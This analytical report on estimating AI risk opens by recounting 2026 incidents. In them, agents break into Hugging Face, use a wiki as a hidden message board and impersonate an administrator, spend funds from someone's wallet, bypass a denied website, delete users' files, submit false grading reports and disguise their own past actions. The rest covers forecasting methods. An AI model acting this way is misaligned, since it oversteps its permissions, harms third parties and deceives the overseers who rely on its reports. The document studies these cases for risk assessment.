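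The damage was limited. The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and many of its login details, and copied some private test material to a public page. They also got into a program that a customer was running at another cloud company, and later into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The company called the incident a "warning shot", locked away the research model and delayed some training.

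OpenAI was slow to notice its own part in the intrusion. In late May, a team there had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know what that behavior meant, and the tests resumed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off two days later, and on 20 July staff found that the intruder was OpenAI's own.

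Whether this was a new kind of harm depends on how it is described. Computer intrusion is decades old, and human hackers could have broken into Hugging Face. But in older cases, somebody wanted the program to get in. Even Robert Morris, who didn't want his worm to do damage, intended it to enter other people's computers. Nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to break into Hugging Face. In Brenner's terms, there was conduct and a forbidden result but no human intent, which makes the event closer to an industrial accident than to a crime.

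It was the first event of its type to become famous, but an earlier one had begun in mid-May, when OpenAI's agents started using an old German-language wiki as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, and some of them impersonated an administrator. Outside researchers published the evidence in early September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it hadn't disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

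### Four very different counts

OpenAI then began publishing incident reports under a new framework, starting with the six that Fortune covered in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By 16 October its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases dated from January to 6 October. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

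In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. In another, a model under test found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the model described the funds as "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload false reports of its findings.

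Others have counted differently. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that stayed anonymous. METR also judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, but left most of them off the list. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for a data security company, reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 188 in which an agent did damage with no attacker involved.

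*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 26 September, gives a far larger total than any of these. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most weren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The incidents included failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some came from company tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, and several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown.

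These four counts differ by a factor of more than a thousand because they use different criteria. OpenAI's page covers the cases the company has chosen to publish, METR selects the most interesting ones, Halamish and Tokarev count only cases that caused actual damage, and the Axios figure includes almost anything an outside evaluator would consider a problem.

None of the four totals can be converted to a base rate, because none comes with the number of opportunities for an incident. For example, 20,000 incidents would be a rate of 4% in 500,000 test runs but 0.4% in five million. Anthropic has published a few proper rates. In one experiment, its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. But Anthropic had designed the experiment so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary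 use.

Incidents outside laboratories are less dramatic but more useful for estimating the risks customers face. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class.

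No outbreak of an AI-driven worm is known, but in 2026 researchers in Canada and Britain built one on a freely available AI model. They kept it in an isolated test environment, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, so OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat* classes it as a hazard rather than an incident.

### Did the agents go "rogue"?

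Headlines about these events usually say that the agents "went rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody objects that calling software "rogue" treats it as a person and hides more important issues. An employer can plausibly bear little of the blame for what a rogue employee does. But at OpenAI, people reduced the safeguards, set tasks that may have been impossible, and failed to watch what happened.

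The word fits some other cases even less well. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models hacked outside companies during tests, and Meta disclosed one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all four happened because a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents got out on their own, whereas the models in these four cases already had internet access.

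Martin's point matters for forecasting because a single rate for "rogue AI" would average two kinds of incident with different causes, and would be wrong for both. A contractor can correct a wrong setting in an afternoon, and the rate of that accident should then fall to almost nothing. A tendency to look for ways around restrictions comes from how companies train the models, and may get worse as the models become more capable.

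Human error doesn't fully explain these incidents either. The contractor's mistake explains how the models could reach other companies, but not why they attacked them. In July, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an agent that invented several identities to get harmful code into a public software project, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. This differs from an ordinary software fault, whether or not the agent had any feelings. "Unauthorised action" is a less dramatic term than "going rogue", but it fits all of these cases without settling who is to blame.

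### The forecasts of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors. They considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts ran to early 2023. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, to make new ones possible, and to make attacks in general more effective, better targeted and harder to trace.

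The best forecast in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) was voice fraud. The paper pointed out that most people can't imitate a voice convincingly, that software was learning to, and that nothing obvious would stop the copies from becoming perfect. The fraudulent call to the British energy firm came 13 months after it was published. The paper also correctly predicted that criminals would use AI to write personal messages to many victims at once, and that attackers would exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI systems. Its list of such attacks included altered images and corrupted training data, but not taking over a system by writing to it in plain English.

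"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted AI-driven hacking too early. It identified no documented attack that used AI, but it cited a survey in which 62% of people at a security conference expected one within a year. The first large hacking campaign that an AI system mostly ran by itself became public in November 2025, almost three years after the report's forecast period ended. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Some of the report's more dramatic scenarios haven't happened, including one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister.

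Brundage and colleagues wrote that these scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. That caveat was honest, but it makes the report hard to prove wrong. It lists dozens of possibilities without probabilities, so any reader in 2026 can find several that look like accurate predictions.

### The ranking of 2019

A two-day workshop at University College London (UCL) in February 2019 went further by ranking the threats. Its 31 participants were 14 academics, ten public officials and seven people from business. They considered threats up to 15 years ahead.

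They worked in groups of four to six and judged each crime on four scales: the harm to victims, the profit to the criminal (which could be terror or revenge as well as money), how achievable the crime was, and how hard it would be to defeat. For each scale, a group placed the crimes on a board of 16 squares in seven columns, with room for four in the middle column and only one at each end. The organisers converted the columns into scores from −3 to +3, averaged them across the groups, merged similar crimes into 18 threats, and put the four scales on a common footing. They then calculated:

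Severity = the lower of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

A high defeatability score means the crime is hard to stop. Suppose a crime scores 1.5 for achievability, −1 for defeatability, 1.2 for harm and 0.9 for profit. The first two scores add up to 0.5 and the last two to 2.1, and the crime's severity is the lower sum, 0.5. A very harmful crime therefore can't rank high if it is easy to prevent, and neither can an easy crime that brings little harm or profit.

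This method ranks the crimes but gives no probabilities. Each group had to put something in the board's top column, even if everyone thought all the crimes were unlikely. The table compares the six top-ranked threats with events up to late 2026.

| Top six threats | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | Yes, from March 2019 |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | No known attack |
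| Tailored phishing | Yes, but nobody knows how much of it uses AI |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Only on a small scale |
| Large-scale blackmail | Partly |
| AI-written fake news | Yes, with unclear effects |

Impersonation ranked first overall. It scored high on all four scales, though lower on profit than on the other three. The voice fraud in Britain followed a month later. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were fake.

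Disruption has so far been minor compared with the power cuts and gridlock that the participants imagined. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The participants also expected blackmailers to use AI to comb through personal data for secrets. A criminal did use Claude in 2025 to extort money from at least 17 organisations, but blackmailers have also threatened individuals with fake sexual images, a form of blackmail the participants had not described.

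The prediction that driverless vehicles would be used in attacks is the only one that has clearly failed so far, although the forecast period runs until 2034. The participants noted that barriers would stop a driverless car as well as any other. People who attack crowds with vehicles still do the driving themselves, perhaps because that is simpler.

Three of the six predictions clearly came true and two partly did. That is a good result, but the categories were broad, and tailored phishing and fake news already existed without AI. Predicting that criminals would automate them was safer than predicting a harm with no precedent.

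### What both lists missed

Neither list gave much attention to fabricated sexual images, even though deepfakes were circulating before either came out. Brundage and colleagues treated pornographic deepfakes as an early sign that people would stop trusting video evidence. The UCL participants discussed fake videos of politicians and fake calls to elderly parents. But later in 2019, the research firm Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic.

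UCL's scoring may have contributed to this. Participants tended to rate crimes against one person below crimes against society, and ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because it had "no meaningful scope for operating at scale". AI-generated sexual images also harm one person at a time, but the software lets thousands of people make them. The ranking would have been different if participants had added up many small or private harms.

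Both groups also left out harm that nobody intends, so they couldn't have predicted the chatbot cases or the Hugging Face break-in. Brundage and colleagues did this deliberately, noting that other researchers were already studying unintended harm. They also set aside the danger that competing companies would cut corners on safety. They did imagine chatbots that win people's trust over long conversations, but these were run by criminals.

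Some of those other researchers had come much closer. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose lead author also contributed to the 2018 report, described *reward hacking*, in which an AI system finds a way to get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI found an example that year in a boat-racing game, where the program kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The agents at Hugging Face did something similar but were far more capable. Researchers had therefore foreseen this type of failure ten years ahead but, like the people who warned about armed drones, didn't say when it would happen.

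An even earlier hint of the danger of chatbots came in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a very simple program that only turned people's own words into questions. He was disturbed to find that people confided in it and became attached to it, but nobody seems to have predicted that a death could follow.

### The beginnings of a base rate

In 2018, there were no published cases of AI agents breaking into other people's computers. By late 2026 there were dozens, so people thinking about the risk no longer had to rely on science fiction or comparisons with computer worms. Insurers could start studying which customers have accidents, how much those accidents cost and which precautions help.

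The insurer would still have to rely mostly on what companies choose to reveal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws the United States has passed so far wouldn't cover these events. OpenAI has published more than most AI companies, which may make it look worse than a competitor that searched less carefully or said nothing. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

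Most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's list happened in May and June, and few happened later. The problem could have been fading by autumn, since OpenAI has strengthened its controls, but some later incidents may not have been discovered yet. OpenAI didn't discover three of the June incidents until August or September. If later discoveries take as long, many incidents from August and September won't be known until the end of the year.

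Even a complete count would go out of date quickly. House fires in 1980 were a poor guide to those in 2018, but fires had 38 years to change. By October 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its leading model and had cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. A rate calculated from the May and June incidents would describe models and safeguards the company no longer used.

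## How can a probability be put on something that has never happened?

Nobody has reported an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory, but an insurer might still want to know the probability of an outbreak next year. It might also ask how likely AI is to cause a harm that nobody has imagined. These questions need different methods, because a forecaster can at least count the years without a worm outbreak but can't count the times an unimagined harm failed to happen.

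### No events in n trials

Dividing past events by past opportunities gives zero for anything that has never happened. Zero is clearly wrong when there have been few opportunities, since three safe flights don't prove that a new aircraft can't crash. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method, now called the *rule of succession*.

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of producing the event, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The chance of n trials without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The estimate for the next trial is then the average of p, weighted by how well each value explains the n quiet trials. With both integrals running from 0 to 1:

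∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

This is the same as starting with two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without. A common alternative, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, puts more weight on values of p close to 0 or 1. It amounts to starting with half an event and half a non-event, so the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1).

A more cautious forecaster can find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the record. This is usually taken to be the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of n trials passing without the event. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the *rule of three*.

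| Trials without an event | Laplace, 1/(n + 2) | Beta(0.5, 0.5), 0.5/(n + 1) | Upper bound, 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

The highest figure in each row is about six times the lowest, and more trials without an event don't narrow that ratio. Different priors normally lead to similar answers once there is enough data, but not when the data contain no events.

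Laplace's rule also implies that anything possible will happen eventually. After n trials without the event, the chance of m more without it is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which shrinks towards zero as m grows. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that leaves some probability that the event will never happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) says such adjustments bring the predictions closer to common sense. If a forecaster starts with even odds that a harm is impossible, and otherwise uses Laplace's prior, then after 30 trials without the harm the estimate for the next one is 1/32², or about 0.1%, compared with 3.1% under Laplace's own rule. The lower figure is often more sensible, because some feared harms are false alarms.

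The rule of three is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require it for side effects that didn't appear in a company's trials, and that the results can be odd. Suppose none of 3,000 people in a trial had liver failure, and doctors later report ten cases among a million patients. The rule of three gives a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, while the reports suggest 1 in 100,000. Regulators don't want companies to use the lower figure, presumably because doctors report only some of the cases they see.

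Multiplying upper bounds also causes trouble, because their pessimism compounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* finds. For example, a disaster might require three independent failures, none of which has occurred in 30 tests. Multiplying three upper bounds of 10% gives 1 in 1,000, while multiplying three Laplace estimates gives about 1 in 33,000. Each bound is about three times the Laplace estimate, but the product is more than 30 times too high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and that forecasters should build what they know into the prior.

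### What counts as a trial?

Each patient in a drug study can be counted as a trial, but it is less clear what counts as a trial for an earthquake or a computer worm. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If each trial is a decade, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each trial is a year, the chance over the same decade is 48%. The chance approaches 50% as the trials get shorter.

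Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance of an event in the next t years is:

t/(T + t)

No militant attack with a chemical or biological weapon carried by a drone is on record in the twenty or so years since the early warnings. The formula therefore gives a 5/25, or 20%, chance of such an attack in the next five years. That is probably too high, because the formula doesn't account for how hard these weapons are to make. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

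New technologies have short records. For a technology that is one year old, the formula gives any particular harm a 50% chance of happening in the coming year, however far-fetched. A forecaster who applied the formula to 100 possible harms would expect 50 of them within that year.

The choice of method matters much less once there are events to count. Chile had 14 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 1906 and 2022. Sevilla and Erdil's method gave a 56% chance of another before 2030, and Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial, gave about 60%.

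### Inventions that might have ended the world

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used one of these formulas to estimate a prior for human extinction caused by superhuman *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that is better than people at virtually every mental task.

One of his approaches treats past inventions as trials. He picked inventions from a timeline if he could describe how they might have caused a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. None caused one, so he applied the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate, which he writes as 1/(2 + 2n). He counted the inventions in three ways. The table shows his estimates for the 50 years after an invention, with the number of trials each one implies.

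| What counts as a trial | Trials | Estimated chance of extinction | Highest rate with a 1% chance of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Each distinct category of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from today's emerging technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

For the last row, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly fear could cause extinction, and used it to estimate how many past inventions would have seemed as dangerous. The highest estimate is ten times the lowest, although all three describe the same history. One argument for the smaller counts is that inventions of the same kind aren't independent trials. If one kind of gun was never going to wipe out humanity, we learn little more from surviving a slightly better one.

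Freitas-Groff expects these figures to be too high and suggests treating them as a rough upper bound. The prior starts with a 50% chance that the first threatening invention causes extinction, and it leaves out the hundreds of thousands of years people have already survived. The record could not have contained an extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down.

He gives more weight to a comparison with animals. About half of all species of large animals died out after people reached their part of the world. If humans are the only relevant case of a much more intelligent species, the prior for extinction is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average per species is 6.25%. Averaged over about 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%. The three figures differ only because each uses a different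 reference class.

Estimates based on other supposed threats to humanity, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, are much lower, at most 0.056% over 50 years. Freitas-Groff also tried to extrapolate from AI incidents that had killed people, but so few had occurred that he calls this fitting "a square peg into a round hole".

His priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His averages run from about 0.03% to 4%, mainly because he uses two kinds of average. The *arithmetic mean* divides the sum of the estimates by their number, so one high estimate can dominate it. The *geometric mean* multiplies the estimates and takes a root, so very low estimates pull it down. For example, 10% and 0.001% have an arithmetic mean of about 5% and a geometric mean of 0.1%. In his 50-year figures, the choice of average alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

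Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that listing the comparisons at least shows which one someone needs to reach a high or low number. That is a good reason to list them. Somebody who puts the risk at 50% is probably relying on what humans did to large animals, and can explain why the apes don't count. But the range is far too wide for an insurer to set a premium, and Freitas-Groff presents it only as a starting point.

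### What quiet years are worth

Years without a harm should make it seem less likely, but often not by much. Suppose a harm has a 20% chance of arriving in the 20 years after people get access to a technology, and is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period. In 100 such cases, we would expect the harm to arrive in 20, including five in the first five years. If five years pass without the harm, those five cases are ruled out. The harm still arrives in 15 of the remaining 95, so its probability has fallen only from 20% to about 16%.

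In general, if the starting probability is q, the period is L years and s of them have been quiet, the remaining probability is:

q(1 − s/L) / (1 − qs/L)

The length of the period has a large effect. Past harms had a median lag of about five years from the access date, but hijacking took 12 years and ozone loss 55. The table starts from 20% in each case.

| Quiet years so far | Harm would come within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
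|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7% | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

Quiet years don't settle a disagreement between people whose first estimates were far apart, either. With a 20-year period, five quiet years multiply everyone's odds by three-quarters. Someone who started at 80% would still be at 75%, and someone who started at 20% would be at 16%.

The total chance falls only because less time remains. The chance of the harm arriving in the next year rises slightly, from 1% at the start to 1.05% after five years without it.

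All these figures assume that the harm is equally likely to come early or late. If the number of users doubles every year and the risk grows with it, only about 3% of the risk over ten years falls in the first five. Five years without harm would then lower the probability from 20% to 19.5%, rather than to 11.1%. A lack of harm in the first few years is therefore poor evidence that a fast-growing product is safe.

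Quiet years are even weaker evidence of safety if nobody was looking properly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a treatment reportedly had no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. The same questions apply to crimes and AI incidents. Nobody noticed the forged stamps at the London Stock Exchange for more than 25 years. In the 20-year example, if there was only a 50% chance that someone would have noticed the harm, five years with no reported harm lower the probability that it has happened or will happen from 20% to 18%.

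### Choosing a better starting point

The 20% in these examples was invented. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, offers a less arbitrary way to choose a starting probability. He was forecasting when researchers would develop AGI, counting from the start of AI research in 1956. Laplace's rule would have given them a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Using months instead of years as trials would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, so the rule's starting estimates were far too high, and 64 years of failure didn't fully correct them.

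Davidson's method requires four choices. The forecaster decides when to start counting and what counts as a trial, then estimates the chance of success on the first trial, 1/N, from comparable projects. The last choice is a number v, which controls how quickly failures reduce the estimate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is:

1/(N + n/v)

When N is 2, the formula gives Laplace's rule if v is 1 and the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimate if v is 0.5.

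Davidson preferred a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. With v at 1, 64 years of failure reduce 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364, whereas under Laplace's rule they reduce 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. When an event seemed unlikely from the start, its absence is unsurprising and changes the estimate little. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was only weak evidence against its arriving by 2036. Anyone who thought AGI by 2036 very unlikely must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

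His final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because his method deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving. He acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence.

The method can be used for harms too. Suppose that one in four comparable technologies had caused a certain kind of harm within ten years of the access date. With v at 1, the chance of at least one event in the first n trials is n/(N − 1 + n), so a one-in-four chance over ten years gives N = 31. After five years without the harm, the chance of it occurring in the next year falls from 1 in 31 to 1 in 36, and the chance over the next five years is 12.5%. Nobody knows whether "one in four" is roughly right, because historians have mostly studied technologies that did cause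 new harms.

What counts as a trial matters just as much. Suppose a product's users have doubled every year for ten years without any harm. If each year is a trial, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 9% chance of harm in the eleventh year. If each user's year is a trial, the eleventh year has about as many trials as the previous ten combined, so the chance is 50%. Davidson's estimates were two to four times as high when he counted researchers' work or computing power instead of years. For most harms, counting uses is probably better than counting years, because a product can't hurt anyone while nobody uses it.

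### Harms that nobody has listed

These formulas don't work for a harm that nobody has thought of, because there is no event to count trials for. But a list of harms that have already happened can show how often new types are still turning up. The mathematician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this rate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

An invented log of 200 incidents with AI agents shows how the *Good–Turing estimate* works.

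| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Deleted files | 90 |
| Leaked private data | 50 |
| Made purchases without permission | 30 |
| Cheated on a test | 18 |
| Twelve other types, seen once each | 12 |

The chance that the next incident will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents, which here is 12/200, or 6%. This is because, if the log were read in random order, the last incident would be of a new type only if it was one of the 12 whose type occurs only once, and the chance of that is exactly 12 in 200. If the next incident comes from the same source, it should have about the same chance of being new. Over the next ten incidents, the chance of at least one new type would be roughly 46%.

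The estimate depends on how finely the incidents are sorted. If the 12 rare incidents were put into three broad groups of four, no type would have been seen only once, and the estimate would be zero. Describing every incident in full detail would produce 200 unique types and an estimate of 100%. The same difficulty makes it hard to say whether car theft was a new crime.

Counting related incidents separately can also distort the estimate. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and a log could record that as one incident or as 700. If 80 of the deletions in the invented log came from one faulty program on a single night, counting them as one would be fairer and would raise the estimate to 12/121, or about 10%.

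The most serious weakness of Good–Turing is that it assumes future incidents will come from the same source as past ones. Suppose a company has a long log from a chatbot that can only write text, and every type of incident in it has occurred many times. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is then close to zero. If the company now gives the chatbot a browser and a bank account, it can do harm in ways the old log couldn't have contained. The estimate would still be close to zero, just when new harms had become most likely. Similarly, a 1987 log of infections on personal computers would not have helped predict worms on the Internet. Good–Turing can suggest how incomplete a list is for the current technology, but not what the next version will add or how serious a new harm would be.

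Engineers can also estimate the probability of an accident that hasn't happened by combining the known failure rates of a system's parts, as they do for damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapt this method to AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Because a modern AI model doesn't divide neatly into parts with known failure rates and may fail in new ways, they ask assessors for broad ranges, such as a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. They also recommend a generous margin for unforeseen risks.

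Giving a broad range is more honest than giving a falsely precise number, but ranges widen quickly when combined. If each of three independent steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. Nobody can determine from past records how large a margin to leave for unforeseen risks when the technology keeps changing.

### Imagining disasters and pricing them

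The US government's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate what it would cost them if a car bomb exploded on a street corner in Atlanta and scattered radioactive caesium over 10 kilometres. No such attack has ever happened, but the scenario specified the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods affected. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes regular exercises like this for AI.

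Dark speculation divides possible catastrophes into three groups: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Most risk analysis relies on the first group. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this mistake the *Lucretius problem*, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. Dark speculation aims to help people imagine harms in the third group before they happen.

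To add up the risks, Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model called a *compound Poisson process*. The total loss by time t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, which occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is λ multiplied by the average loss, so a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $5 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year. But there is an 82% chance that a decade will pass without one, and an analyst who estimated λ from that decade by dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of years would get zero.

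In each round, an agency writes a new detailed scenario and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, who estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The underwriters also revise their estimates for harms that have happened. The agency then combines all the estimates and publishes the results. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Writing out the attack step by step also shows where someone could have stopped it.

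Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to prevent exaggeration, since an underwriter who didn't write a story has less reason to defend it and can call it absurd. Each added detail makes a good story seem more believable, even though it makes the story less probable. A bomb on that exact corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is extremely unlikely, so underwriters have to judge the probability of a wider group of similar attacks. They also have to keep these groups from overlapping, or they will count some losses twice.

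Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the expected loss. If the analyst counts only a fraction π of an imagined risk, the error is (π − 1) × λ × the average loss, where λ is the expected number of events per year. Suppose underwriters give a scenario a 1% chance per year and a cost of $10 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst who counts 30% of that gets $30 million, which is $70 million too low.

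That result is weaker than it sounds, because the error is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. If the real chance is 0.1% a year, the true expected loss is $10 million. The underwriters are $90 million too high, while the analyst who mostly ignored the scenario is only $20 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues exclude such cases from their main comparison by assuming that the analyst never has the better estimate. They also assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. They consider over-anxious underwriters separately, and accept that these could trigger an unjustified alarm.

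The crucial question is whether errors average out. They may not, since nobody learns how much an imaginary disaster would have cost, and underwriters could keep making the same mistake in every round. Scoring forecasters on their past judgments, as Knight suggests, would help a little. The agency could ask the same underwriters about smaller, more frequent events and check their answers, though people who predict small losses well may not predict catastrophes well.

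The model makes two further simplifying assumptions. The first is that nobody forgets a scenario once somebody has imagined it. But in May 2026 one team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet, and the people who needed to know that in July didn't understand what it meant. The second is that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely, whereas D. B. Cooper's hijacking inspired a series of imitators. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can cluster in this way, and think the model could be adapted.

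They also warn that a badly behaved AI system could read the published scenarios and choose a harm that isn't among them. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but that would make it harder for others to check or improve them. Human attackers could learn from the scenarios too.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it produces new scenarios. Such speculation does improve the list of possible harms, since it can only add to it, but a few wildly inflated estimates could make the estimate of total risk less accurate than before. Carpenter and colleagues say the best test is to try the process and see whether it is useful.

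Such a trial could also give a rough estimate of how many harms remain unlisted, using the fish-counting method that researchers applied to early X-ray workers. Suppose two independent teams each list 40 possible harms, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's harms, so its 40 are probably about a quarter of all the harms that such teams could think of. That gives a total of about 160. Together the teams listed 70, so about 90 remain unlisted. But the method covers only harms that somebody on such a team could imagine, so in 1930 it would have missed the damage that CFCs later did to the ozone layer.

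## What do past cases imply about AI risks that have no precedent?

Forecasters who start from the same history can reach very different probabilities for an AI catastrophe. They disagree about what past technologies can teach us about AI. Some conclude from this history that AI is probably safe, some think it doesn't help, and others see good reasons in it to worry. Writing out the premises makes these positions easier to judge.

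### The clean record of past technologies

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Today that would mean about 80 million deaths. With this definition, the case for a low starting probability is:

1. People have developed a great many technologies.
2. None of them has caused a catastrophe.
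3. AI is a new technology.
4. So AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, unless it differs from the others in a way that matters.

Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 17 events that met his definition: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed 10% of humanity were about a tenth as common, which gives a 5% chance of one in any 25-year period. He also looked at technological disasters, but their death tolls were much smaller.

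The second premise depends on how one describes a cause. Steinhardt lists war as the cause whatever weapons the armies used. Most of the catastrophes on his list also had several causes. For example, drought, famine and disease caused many of the deaths in China's Taiping Rebellion. A technology could therefore have contributed to several of these events without appearing on the list. A technology that killed 70 million people by itself could also fail to qualify.

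The first premise has a bigger problem, because most technologies could never have killed 1% of humanity. The safety of zip fasteners, for example, is no evidence about the safety of nuclear weapons. If we count only technologies that could plausibly have killed that many people, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, the clean record covers only a handful of cases. Freitas-Groff's estimates varied tenfold for the same reason.

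Steinhardt looks for what past catastrophes had in common. Some were huge natural events. Others involved organisms that copied themselves and that their victims had not adapted to, or organised groups of people who wanted land or power. AI has some of these properties, since it can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could probably train AI systems to cooperate in larger groups than people can. Very few other technologies have these properties. Steinhardt used his list of past catastrophes to estimate a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to that, based on his own judgment.

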